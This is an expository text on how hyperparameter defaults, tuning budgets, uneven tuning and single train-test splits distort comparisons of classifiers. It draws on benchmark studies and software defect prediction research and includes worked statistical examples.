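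Boosted trees and support vector machines lose performance at their default settings for different reasons. The computed default for boosting has 4,168 trees instead of 500 and a learning rate of 0.018 instead of 0.3, and these values recover more than half of the loss on new data sets. The library's author could adopt them. For support vector machines, the best kernel and the best $\gamma$ vary so much between data sets that no single configuration does well on most of them. Even a good default leaves most of the loss, so a fair comparison has to tune support vector machines on each data set.

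Elastic net's top ranking is less secure because one data set accounts for more than half of its average loss. With a default computed from all 38 data sets, that average was 0.024, of which 0.013 came from a single data set with a loss of about 0.5. The table also overstates what practitioners can gain from tuning, because it compares each default with the best of 100,000 predicted scores. In a real search, they try perhaps 50 or 100 configurations and choose among them using noisy validation scores.

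### Hyperparameters that can keep their defaults

Even when an algorithm needs tuning, some of its hyperparameters may not. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2018) fixed one hyperparameter at a default, tuned the others, and measured how much the error increased compared with tuning all of them. They call this increase the *tuning risk*. They tested random forests and support vector machines on 59 data sets. Each search tried 100 random configurations and was repeated ten times. For most hyperparameters, they set the default to the value that appeared most often among the ten best configurations on each of the other data sets.

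A high p-value does not prove that a default is harmless, so Weerts and colleagues used a *non-inferiority test*. The test starts by assuming that fixing the hyperparameter raises the median error by at least 1% in relative terms, such as from 10% to 10.1%. The default passes only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption.

| Learning algorithm | Fixed hyperparameter | Average relative change in error | Passed the test |
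|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Minimum rows per leaf | −5.1% | Yes |
| Random forest | Minimum rows for a split | −1.1% | Yes |
| Random forest | Resampling of rows | −0.5% | Yes |
| Random forest | Splitting criterion | +0.4% | Yes |
| Random forest | Features per split, library default | +3.1% | Yes |
| Random forest | Features per split, computed default | +7.4% | No |
| Support vector machine | Shrinking (a speed-up in training) | 0.0% | Yes |
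| Support vector machine | Tolerance for stopping | +0.1% | Yes |
| Support vector machine | $C$ | +2.5% | No |
| Support vector machine | $\gamma$, library default | +5.0% | No |
| Support vector machine | $\gamma$, computed default | +46.0% | No |

In several rows, fixing a hyperparameter reduced the error. This can happen because 100 random trials sample a space of several hyperparameters sparsely, and fixing one at a good value leaves all 100 trials for the others. An exhaustive search would include the default, so it could never do worse.

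A default can pass the test and still perform badly on some data sets. The library's default for the number of features per split passed although the average error rose by 3.1%, because the test concerns the median and the error rose sharply on only a few data sets. Failing the test does not prove harm, since the result for $C$ would have been significant on its own (p = 0.034) but was not after the correction for running 11 tests. Weerts and colleagues also fixed only one hyperparameter at a time. Their results help a researcher decide which hyperparameters to leave out of a search, but they do not show that an algorithm with all its hyperparameters at default performs as well as a tuned one.

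The other argument for defaults is that they show what ordinary users get. Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, examine this for anomaly detection, the search for unusual cases in data. The case for defaults should be strongest here, because the data usually have no labels to tune on. They accept that default scores are relevant if users have no automatic way to find better settings and don't try to find them, but doubt that many users are like that. Someone who cares about the result will usually label a few cases and use them to choose the settings.

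They also point out that a new method has no default until its inventors pick one, possibly on data sets that overlap with the benchmark. That overlap would give the method an advantage that readers of the results can't see. But reporting each method's best possible score is unrealistic, because it assumes that users always find the ideal settings. In tests of six detectors on 16 data sets, the conclusions about which detectors were better depended on whether the settings were default, ideal or validation-tuned.

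### Defaults tuned in advance

Computed defaults are a compromise between library defaults and a full search. Someone does the compute-intensive tuning once, on many data sets, and everyone else uses the result. Mantovani and colleagues tested their pool of preset configurations on support vector machines. They randomly divided 150 data sets into two halves, tuned on data sets from one half, and evaluated the resulting configurations on the other. They repeated this with five divisions and ten random seeds, which produced 50 configurations.

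Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. The defaults of three popular libraries averaged 0.644, the pool 0.706, and a random search over 300 configurations on each data set 0.719. The pool closed about 83% of the gap between the library defaults and the random search. The random search was significantly better than every library default on 89 of the 150 data sets, but it was significantly better than both the defaults and the pool on only 38.

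The 0.706 comes from trying all 50 configurations on each data set and keeping the best, so it is the score of a small search rather than of a new default. It is also somewhat optimistic, because the reported scores are the same ones used to choose the best configuration. The experiment does show that 50 well-chosen configurations can nearly match 300 random ones.

In *Better by Default*, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) looked for one good set of default settings for each algorithm. They tuned the defaults of three boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an improved neural network, RealMLP, on 118 data sets, then tested them on 90 others. They summarized the error rates with a shifted geometric mean, which adds 0.01 to each error and averages the logarithms. On this scale, a reduction from 0.02 to 0.01 counts about 17 times as much as one from 0.42 to 0.41, whereas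 an ordinary average would count them equally.

On the 118 data sets used to choose them, the tuned defaults for boosting were competitive with a search of 50 random configurations on each data set. On the new data sets, they were worse than that search but still considerably better than the library defaults, so some of their apparent quality was specific to the original collection. The network's tuned defaults carried over to the new data sets with hardly any loss. Holzmüller and colleagues also ran all four algorithms at their tuned defaults and kept whichever did best on validation data. This was faster on average than a 50-configuration search for a single algorithm and about as accurate as the best of those searches.

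Such defaults replace a library author's arbitrary choices and require only one training run, but they still depend on the data sets and the measure used to tune them. On the new classification data sets, Probst and colleagues' XGBoost defaults outperformed Holzmüller and colleagues' own, perhaps because Probst and colleagues had used data sets more similar to the new ones. Holzmüller and colleagues had tuned for error rate. Scoring by AUC instead favoured the boosted trees over the network, RealMLP, partly because RealMLP uses a training technique that can harm AUC. Holzmüller and colleagues do not know how well their defaults work for data sets with fewer than 1,000 rows or with missing numerical values.

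Tuned defaults can also bias comparisons. If a new method's defaults were tuned on a hundred data sets and its rivals keep their library defaults, any gain from that tuning looks like an advantage of the method itself. Holzmüller and colleagues avoided this by tuning the defaults of the boosting programs too. They still warn against reading their results as a comparison of network architectures, because they did not equalize other aspects of training.

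### Default settings in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 show that how much performance algorithms lose at default settings still varies greatly. *TabArena* (2025), a large benchmark of methods for tabular data, reports scores with and without tuning. On its hiva_agnostic data set, tuning reduced the random forest's log loss from 0.263 to 0.174, while CatBoost's went from 0.176 to 0.177. Log loss penalizes a model for giving low probability to the correct class, so lower is better. The forest therefore looks far worse than CatBoost at default settings but is slightly ahead after tuning. On another data set, heloc, tuning changed the AUC of the main tree-based methods by no more than 0.005.

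*Beyond IID* (2026) contains a milder example, from a data set on human resources. Tuning reduced the random forest's error from 0.208 to 0.198 and raised CatBoost's from 0.195 to 0.196. CatBoost's lead shrank from 0.013 to 0.002, which is within the reported uncertainty. In both benchmarks the random forest, the least tunable algorithm in Probst and colleagues' table, gained more from tuning than a boosting program did. Each result comes from a single data set, and CatBoost, which Probst and colleagues did not test, has unusually good defaults. An average over 38 data sets is a poor predictor of what tuning will do on another data set, or with a different measure or program.

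Tuning can reduce a classifier's performance when data are scarce. *Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026) compared several classifiers trained on samples as small as 500 rows. Tuning improved scores by 2–4% on average, but XGBoost did better at its defaults in the 500-row experiment. The paper's explanation is that the search overfitted the cross-validation folds. This is plausible, but the defaults might also have won by chance.

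*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 23 models on biomedical tables, shows how much computing time tuning can take. It tried up to 100 configurations in addition to the default for nearly every model. Tuning and refitting the selected models took 95% of the total of about 5,334 hours, and the default runs took 5%.

Some newer methods try to avoid tuning by building variation in hyperparameters into the model. *TabPack* (2026) combines many neural networks, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters. Its developers compared it with a version whose networks all shared one carefully tuned configuration, and concluded that random sampling mainly reduces the need for tuning rather than improving accuracy. For such a method, the difference between default and tuned performance matters much less.

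### How the search budget decides the winner

The ranking of tuned classifiers can depend on how long a study searched for hyperparameters, so saying only that it tuned them is not enough. Suppose classifier A has an accuracy of 0.80 whatever its hyperparameters, while classifier B reaches 0.85 with one configuration in five and 0.70 with the rest. A researcher tries random configurations for B and keeps the one with the best validation score. Suppose also that these scores measure accuracy exactly.

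With one trial, B's expected accuracy is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.73. The chance that $n$ trials all miss the good configurations is $0.8^n$, so the expected best score is

$$0.85 - 0.15 \times 0.8^{n}$$

| Trials of B | Expected best accuracy | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.730 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.754 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.773 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.789 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.801 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.834 | 89% |
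| 20 | 0.848 | 99% |

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on how many trials a researcher can run. A is better with one trial, and B is better with twenty. B's expected score passes A's at the fifth trial, but even then a third of researchers would find A ahead.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that researchers publish the whole curve of expected best validation score against the number of trials. This requires no extra experiments. A researcher who has scored $N$ random configurations can estimate each point on the curve from those scores:

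$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^{*}] = \sum_{v} v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^{n} - \hat{P}(V < v)^{n}\right)$$

Here $V_n^{*}$ is the best of $n$ scores, and $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of observed scores at or below $v$. The bracketed term is the estimated probability that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. If five trials of classifier B gave 0.70 four times and 0.85 once, the formula would reproduce the middle column of the table.

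Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimates are too low on average. The formula treats the $n$ trials as draws with replacement from the $N$ observed scores, so a sample can repeat a mediocre score and miss the best one. If many researchers each ran five trials of B and used the formula for $n = 5$, their estimates would average 0.778. The true value is 0.801, so the bias would put B below A instead of above it. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative. The bias is small when $N$ is much larger than $n$, so the left-hand part of a curve is more trustworthy than its end.

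Dodge and colleagues found real cases in which the better model depends on the number of tuning trials. They compared logistic regression with a convolutional neural network, which looks for informative short word sequences, at grading the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the network was better beyond that. After 50 trials each, the best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. These two figures rank the models correctly for large numbers of trials, but a paper that reported only them would mislead readers who can run just a few.

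A budget can also be measured in time instead of trials. An average training run took 39 seconds for the network on a graphics processor and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor. Logistic regression could complete 250 trials in the time the network needed for ten, so the network would take the lead later if the budget were measured in seconds. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes such comparisons fair. Researchers have used some methods for years and know which ranges to search, and a budget in trials or hours doesn't account for that experience.

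### Tuning the new method more than its rivals

Researchers who propose a method have much more reason to tune it well than to tune its competitors. If a researcher presents classifier B from the example above as a new method after ten trials, and uses B after a single trial as the baseline, the expected scores are 0.834 and 0.73. The paper would report a gain of about ten points over an identical method.

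Dodge and colleagues found signs of this in published results on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers who created SciTail had compared their own new model with three existing ones. Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials each model would need to match its published accuracy. The estimates ranged from two for the simplest baseline to 20 for the new model. With a large budget, all four models did substantially better than their published results, and which model did best depended on the budget. These estimates depend on the search ranges, which Dodge and colleagues had to choose because the original paper gave none.

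They advise readers of such comparisons to check which method had the larger tuning budget. If the method with less tuning won, tuning it more would not have changed the result. If the method with more tuning won, the cause could be the method, the extra tuning or both.

An example from political science shows how much can change when every method is tuned. In *We need to go deeper*, Muchlinski, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional neural network to recognize tweets about electoral violence in Ghana, the Philippines and Venezuela, and reported that their approach was over 30 percent more accurate than earlier models. In *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models*, Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues (2024) downloaded the tweets again and compared the network with three other classifiers, each at default settings and after tuning. One of these was naive Bayes, which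 treats every word as independent evidence.

They measured performance with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are about violence with the share of tweets about violence that the classifier flags. The score is high only if both shares are high.

| Classifier | Ghana, default | Ghana, tuned | Philippines, default | Philippines, tuned | Venezuela, default | Venezuela, tuned |
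|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.000 | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| Random forest | 0.341 | 0.603 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.237 | 0.479 |
| Support vector machine | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.357 | 0.561 | 0.080 | 0.465 |
| Convolutional network | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.356 | 0.500 | 0.319 | 0.304 |

A researcher who tuned the network and left the other methods at their defaults would find the network ahead in all three countries, by 0.604 to 0.381 in Ghana, 0.500 to 0.400 in the Philippines and 0.304 to 0.237 in Venezuela. When every method is tuned, the support vector machine leads in Ghana and the Philippines, and the random forest leads in Venezuela, where the network comes last.

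This does not establish that Muchlinski and colleagues' own comparison was unfair, because the re-analysis used a different network, different settings and a different collection of tweets. The table also gives no margins of error, and some scores look unstable. The random forest's score in the Philippines fell from 0.400 to 0.160 after tuning, so the configuration that scored best on the validation data scored poorly on the test data. But the support vector machine gained at least 0.2 in every country, so it is hard to dismiss the effect of tuning as noise.

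Readers often cannot check whether a comparison has this problem. Arnold and colleagues examined 64 machine-learning papers in three leading political science journals. Only 13 reported both the final hyperparameters and how the researchers had chosen them, and 34 reported neither. Arnold and colleagues add in their appendix that several papers compared a newly proposed model with baselines at default or hand-picked settings. Dodge and colleagues found similar gaps in 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. About three quarters gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

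## Software defect prediction at default and at tuned settings

Software teams rarely have time to test every part of a program thoroughly, so researchers train classifiers to predict which parts contain bugs. A team can then test the riskiest parts first. Each row of the data describes one *module*, which may be a method, a class or a file. The features are measurements of the code, such as its length and number of branches. The label comes from the project's bug records and shows whether anyone found a defect in the module.

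*An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1,585 such experiments appeared between 2019 and 2023. *The Impact of Automated Parameter Optimization on Defect Prediction Models* (Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, 2018) cites a count in which 80% of the 50 most-cited studies in the field relied on the default settings of their software.

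### Five classifiers on 374 data sets

Emmanuel Dapaah and Jens Grabowski also used default settings in *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, which examines how flaws in the data affect five classifiers. They measured five flaws in each of 374 data sets: class imbalance (too few modules of one class), class overlap (defective and clean modules with similar measurements), irrelevant features, noise and outliers. They trained each classifier with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library. They split each data set once, using a *stratified* split, which keeps the proportion of defective modules about the same in the training and test parts.

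They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which gives defective and clean modules equal weight:

| Classifier | Mean balanced accuracy | Standard deviation across data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Support vector machine | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Dapaah and Grabowski conclude that no classifier performs best under all conditions and that the classifiers with higher averages also vary more from one data set to another.

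The support vector machine varied least because it had learned very little. A classifier that labels every module clean has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, because it gets all the clean modules right and all the defective ones wrong. The support vector machine scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on the middle half of the data sets. Dapaah and Grabowski acknowledge this consistent underperformance and attribute it partly to the default settings. Another likely cause is unscaled features, since the preprocessing steps they list do not include rescaling. A module can have thousands of lines but only a few branches, so without rescaling, the line count almost entirely determines the distances the kernel uses.

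In their section on threats to validity, they list both the default settings and the single split. They defend the defaults as common practice and as a protection against selective tuning. They argue that repeating the split would make individual scores less noisy but would not change the patterns they were studying, so they "expect the overall conclusions to remain robust".

### What tuning changed

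In *Automated Parameter Optimization of Classification Techniques for Defect Prediction Models* (2016), Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues tuned 26 techniques on 18 data sets to test how tuning affects defect prediction. They extended the analysis in 2018. They started from 101 public data sets and dropped 78 that had too few defective modules for their number of features (the usual requirement was more than ten per feature), then five more in which most modules were defective. The remaining data sets have between 608 and 23,014 modules.

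They scored the techniques with the *out-of-sample bootstrap*. From a data set of $N$ modules, it draws $N$ at random, allowing repeats, for training. The modules never drawn form the test set. The chance that a given module is never drawn is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.368$$

so about 37% of the modules end up in the test set. The team repeated this 100 times. For tuning, it tried up to five values of each hyperparameter and scored every combination on further bootstrap samples from the training data, so the test modules had no influence on the choice.

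Tuning raised the AUC of C5.0, the tree-boosting program from the 2014 contest, by 6 to 40 percentage points, with a median of 27. The 40-point gain was the largest for any technique on any data set. AdaBoost, single decision trees and several neural networks had median gains of 13 to 24 points. The gain was negligible for ten of the 26 techniques. Random forests and support vector machines gained little or nothing.

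C5.0 gained so much from tuning because its default is a single boosting iteration, which produces one ordinary tree. The tuned setting was 40 iterations, the largest number tried, so the comparison is between one tree and 40 boosted trees. A better default would remove most of the difference. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that 40 iterations worked on all 18 data sets without a significant loss.

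The result for support vector machines is less convincing. For the Gaussian kernel, the search covered only values of the penalty $C$ from 0.25 to 4, whereas Bagnall and Cawley had recommended 256 for Weka. For the linear kernel, the search included only one value of $C$, so it did no tuning. The search for random forests was also narrow, varying only the number of trees, from 10 to 50, but Probst and colleagues also found in broader experiments that tuning random forests adds little.

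Even the random forest's stability depends on the performance measure. Tuning raised its precision by up to 12%, recall by up to 18% and F1 score by up to 15%. These measures and balanced accuracy depend on a fixed cut-off between yes and no predictions, whereas AUC does not. Default settings may therefore have hurt the performance of Dapaah and Grabowski's forest more than the AUC results suggest, which could help explain why it scored below a single tree.

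Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ranked the techniques in groups separated by more than negligible differences. Tuning moved C5.0 from the ninth group to the first, which also contained two other boosting programs, XGBoost and GBM. No technique at default settings reached that group. The random forest was in the second group with or without tuning. The paper describes C5.0 both as "substantially outperforming" the forest and as performing as well as it. Their average ranks, 2.56 for C5.0 and 3.28 for the forest, suggest a modest lead for C5.0. Dapaah and Grabowski tested no boosting program, so tuning their five classifiers could not have shown whether boosting performs best on their data.

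Teams also use these models to learn what defective modules have in common, and tuning can change what they find. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time in the test data and measured how much the error rate rose. They ranked the features by that rise and compared the rankings from the tuned and default models. For the nine techniques with large gains from tuning, 65% of the features in first place stayed there, but only 28% of those in third place did. For techniques with negligible gains, 95% of the features kept their place.

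The computing time was mostly manageable. Tuning took under half an hour for 12 of the techniques on most data sets, but more than three hours for nine others on at least half of the data sets. The team estimated that renting a machine to tune the three slowest techniques would cost less than a dollar at 2017 prices. In 2016 the team recommended tuning in all future studies, but by 2018 it considered tuning unnecessary for techniques such as random forests.

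### Common practice and selective tuning

As Dapaah and Grabowski say, defaults are common in published research, but they differ between programs. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that a random forest has 10 trees by default in one R package, 50 in Matlab, 100 in Weka and 500 in another R package. A score at default settings therefore applies to one library, and often to one version of it, and does not establish which learning algorithm performs best on flawed data.

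A practice's popularity among researchers is also weak evidence that it is sound. Destefanis and colleagues audited a random sample of 101 defect prediction papers from 2019 to 2023 and found at least one problem in 100 of them. In 24 papers the researchers had not validated their models on unseen data, and in seven more the auditors could not tell whether they had. More than a third of the papers on classifiers reported plain accuracy, which is misleading when defects are rare. The number of problems per paper did not fall over the five years.

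The argument about selective tuning is stronger, but Dapaah and Grabowski acknowledge that defaults tend to make support vector machines and neural networks look weaker and trees look stronger, so using defaults throughout did not treat the classifiers equally. They could have tuned all five by the same automatic procedure, as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues did with 26 classifiers. Trying 25 configurations per classifier with five-fold cross-validation would have taken 374 × 5 × 25 × 5 = 233,750 training runs. That is a lot, but many of these tables are small, and naive Bayes needs few configurations.

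### How much one split can hide

The paper does not give the ratio of the split, which matters because the test part may contain very few defective modules. Dapaah and Grabowski accepted data sets with as few as 100 modules and as few as two in the rarer class. Suppose they held out 30% of the modules, a ratio that Destefanis and colleagues give as an example of a typical split. For a data set of 100 modules, the numbers would be:

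| Defective modules in the data set | Defective modules in the test part | Change in balanced accuracy if one more is found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.08 |

The first two rows are plausible. A quarter of the 374 data sets have an imbalance score of 0.91 or more, which by the paper's formula means the rarer class makes up at most about 4% of the modules. It is unclear how many of these data sets are also small.

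With 3 defective and 27 clean modules in the test part, a model that is right about 60% of defective modules and 80% of clean ones in the long run has a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The standard deviation of its measured score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{3} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{27}} \approx 0.15$$

which is as large as the whole spread of the decision tree's scores across the 374 data sets. A different training part would add more variation.

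The defence of the single split is reasonable for averages over many data sets. Independent errors of 0.15 on each of 374 data sets would shift the average by only about 0.008. The actual shift is probably somewhat larger because the data sets are not all independent. Groups named after GitHub and PROMISE, a public collection of defect data, appear in more than one of the three source repositories, so some projects may be counted twice.

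Noise from the split adds to the spread that Dapaah and Grabowski use to measure stability, so averaging does not help with the claim that better classifiers are less stable. Repeated splits would have let them separate this noise from real differences between data sets.

Their main findings are "tipping points", levels of each flaw beyond which classifiers start to perform worse. These are nearly the same for most classifiers, but the agreement probably reflects the data sets the classifiers share more than any natural threshold. Their method, the *explainable boosting machine*, predicts a classifier's score by adding up one curve per flaw, and its software centres each curve so that it averages zero over the data sets. A falling curve then has to cross zero somewhere near the average level of the flaw, whichever classifier it describes. The tipping points are about 0.20 for overlap, 0.65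 to 0.70 for imbalance and 0.94 for irrelevant features, and the average levels are 0.21, 0.68 and 0.96.

Defect prediction research also provides direct evidence against single splits. *An Empirical Comparison of Model Validation Techniques for Defect Prediction Models* (Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) tested ways of estimating a model's performance on 18 software systems. Estimates from a single split had 46% to 229% more bias and 53% to 863% more variance than those from the best techniques. The out-of-sample bootstrap gave the best balance of bias and variance. Afzal, Torkar and Feldt (2012) quote earlier researchers who called it dangerous to judge the accuracy of prediction systems from a few sampled training sets.

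### Differences between research groups

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the choice of classifier matters in defect prediction. In 2008, Lessmann and colleagues compared 22 classifiers on defect data from NASA projects and could not statistically distinguish 17 of them. Ghotra, McIntosh and Hassan repeated the comparison with cleaned NASA data and other projects in *Revisiting the Impact of Classification Techniques on the Performance of Defect Prediction* (2015), and found significant differences between classifiers. McIntosh and Hassan acknowledged in the 2018 tuning paper that the 2015 study had used default settings, so some of the differences may have come from the defaults.

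In *Researcher bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) combined 600 results from 42 studies by 23 research groups. They converted every result to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, and analysed which factors explained the variation. The research group explained 31% of the variation and the classifier 1.3%, and they concluded that results depended more on who did the work than on the methods they used.

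Research groups tend to reuse their data. If one group always works on an easy data set and another on a hard one, nobody can tell whether the group or the data made the difference. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher bias"*, found that 13 of the 23 groups had used only one family of data sets. The results also depend on the order of the factors, because the statistical method credits each factor only with variation that the earlier ones have not explained. Shepperd and colleagues had put the group first, which left 11.2% for the data set. Taken alone, the group and the data set each explain 31% of the variation, and the classifier explains 8.2%.

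To hold the data constant, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues looked only at results on the Eclipse datasets, which come from a large open-source programming tool. The research group and the classifier had nearly equal effects (0.127 and 0.122 on a scale from 0 to 1). The kind of code measurements used had a larger effect, 0.235, in a separate model that left out the research group.

In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* (Shepperd, Hall and Bowes, 2017), the original team objected that the Eclipse results made up only 21% of the data and came from seven groups. They repeated the analysis on the NASA family, with 351 results from 14 groups, and found that research group explained 21.2% of the variation and classifier 4.9%. This is the stronger of the two restricted analyses because it uses more results, all based on the same kind of measurements. But the NASA family contains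 several data sets, and inconsistent versions of them have circulated, so some of the 21.2% may come from differences in the data.

The original claim holds in a weaker form: research groups differ in ways that affect their results, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the analysis. Shepperd and colleagues agree that "research group" probably stands for other factors, such as expertise, and they worry about studies that compare an expert application of one technique with an inexpert application of another. Tuning one technique's hyperparameters more carefully than the other's is an obvious way for this to happen. None of these analyses included hyperparameters as a factor, so nobody knows how much of the difference between groups came from tuning.

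### What a stated limitation excuses

Dapaah and Grabowski write that their results represent "baseline usage", which tells readers what the experiment addressed and means they need not show how tuned classifiers would perform. Their conclusions should then stay within that limitation, but some do not. Their advice to practitioners describes support vector machines as "resilient to overlap". These classifiers score close to 0.5 nearly everywhere and so have almost no accuracy to lose. Their apparent resilience may therefore be a product of the settings that the threats section warns about.

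Tantithamthavorn and colleagues listed several threats to validity in 2018 and tested whether some of them affected their conclusions. They repeated the tuning with three and seven values per hyperparameter instead of five, removed the NASA data because of doubts about its quality, and ranked the techniques again by the Matthews correlation coefficient. Their conclusions held each time, although if the search kept doubling $C$, the largest of seven values would still be far below 256.

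Dapaah and Grabowski offer an expectation that they could have tested. Running all five classifiers at their default settings on ten splits of every data set would take 18,700 training runs, a small fraction of what tuning would need. They could then have reported how much each score varied between splits. Of the 83 papers in the audit with repeated results to summarise, only 32 gave any measure of their spread.

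## How far scores move when the data are split again

Dapaah and Grabowski split each defect data set once and expected that more splits would not change their conclusions. Whether they were right depends on how much scores change when the same data are split again. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer, and researchers have measured the rest for several kinds of model.

### The error in one test score

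Suppose a classifier gets 425 of 500 test cases right, an accuracy of 85%. Another 500 cases from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy $p$ the classifier would have in the long run. If mistakes on different cases are independent, the standard error for $n$ test cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} \approx 0.016$$

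or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that distance on either side, from 81.9% to 88.1%. If two classifiers with accuracies near 85% each get their own 500 cases, the gap between them has to reach 4.4 points before it is significant.

| Test cases | Standard error at 85% (points) | Significant gap, separate test cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
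| 2,000 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Many popular data sets are small enough to belong in the upper rows of the table. Eve and colleagues looked at the most used fifth of the data sets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 cases. If a researcher holds out 20% of 1,000 cases, the test set has 200 cases and the standard error is 2.5 points, which is larger than the gains of a point or two that papers often report.

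### Two classifiers on the same cases

The last column of the table is usually too strict for two classifiers that predict the same test cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the gap. If $b$ is the number of cases that only classifier A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

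Suppose A gets 425 of the 500 cases right and B gets 415. The gap is two points however their mistakes overlap, but the strength of the evidence varies a great deal:

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 62 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the classifiers' mistakes overlap about as much as unrelated mistakes would, and pairing gives no advantage. In the last row, the classifiers mostly fail on the same cases, and the same two-point gap is significant. The two accuracies alone do not show which situation applies, so a paper should also report $b$ and $c$ or publish the individual predictions.

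In the opening hospital example, boosted trees classified 173 of 200 patients correctly and a neural network 168. The network identified ten more of the returning patients, and the trees correctly classified 15 more of the others. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 25 patients, so the standard error of the difference is about five patients or more, and the trees' lead of five is at most about one standard error.

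This calculation accounts only for chance in which cases are in the test set. It can establish that one trained model is better than another. Comparing the learning algorithms also requires accounting for how the trained models would vary with different training rows, seeds and tuning runs.

### Which sources of variation are large

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources of variation separately on five deep-learning tasks. The tasks were recognizing the object in a small photograph, outlining the objects in a larger one, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system.

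For each task, the team fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values and gave a separate seed to each random element of training, including the starting weights, the order of the training cases, and the random alterations some methods make to training images. It then changed one seed 200 times while holding the others constant. To vary the data, the team used the out-of-sample bootstrap, as in the defect prediction studies, so both the training and the test cases changed. For tuning, it held the training seeds fixed and repeated each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

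Resampling the data caused the most variation. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The order of the training cases caused about as much as the starting weights, and so did tuning on average. Half the variance still means about 70% of the standard deviation, so the effects of seeds and tuning are too large to ignore. The sources of variation also interact, so their separate variances do not add up to the total.

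For the three classification tasks among the five, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the variation from resampling roughly matched the value given by the formula for the standard error of a test score. Most of this variation therefore seems to come from the limited number of test cases, and changing the training cases seems to add little. That may not hold for small tables or less stable algorithms.

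The team also compared the noise with published progress and found that the average improvement over the previous best result on these benchmarks was about twice the standard deviation of a single run. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one run, so a new algorithm exactly as good as an old one would lead by at least the average published improvement about 8% of the time by chance.

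Deep-learning researchers who repeat their experiments usually change only the starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this with an ideal procedure that makes every random choice afresh and tunes again for each run. Even on the task where changing only the starting weights worked best, averaging up to 100 runs was only about as precise as averaging two ideal runs. Depending on the task, the average was as precise as that of two to ten ideal runs when only the data changed, and two to 100 when everything except the tuning changed.

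Changing the split between runs adds randomness but makes the average score more precise. If all 100 runs share a test set that happens to be easy, every score is too high, and so is the average. When the split changes each time, the effects of easy and hard test sets partly cancel out. The ideal procedure, which tunes again for every run, took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, while a procedure that tuned once took 21 hours. Changing everything except the tuning therefore gets much of the benefit in about a fiftieth of the time.

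### What remains after averaging over splits

Repeated splits of one data set cannot remove all the noise, because they reuse the same rows. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how much remains. Suppose a researcher makes $K$ random splits with the same proportions and gets the scores $E_1, \dots, E_K$. Each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have covariance $\tau$, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, so the average has variance

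$$\frac{1}{K^2}\left(K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\tau\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

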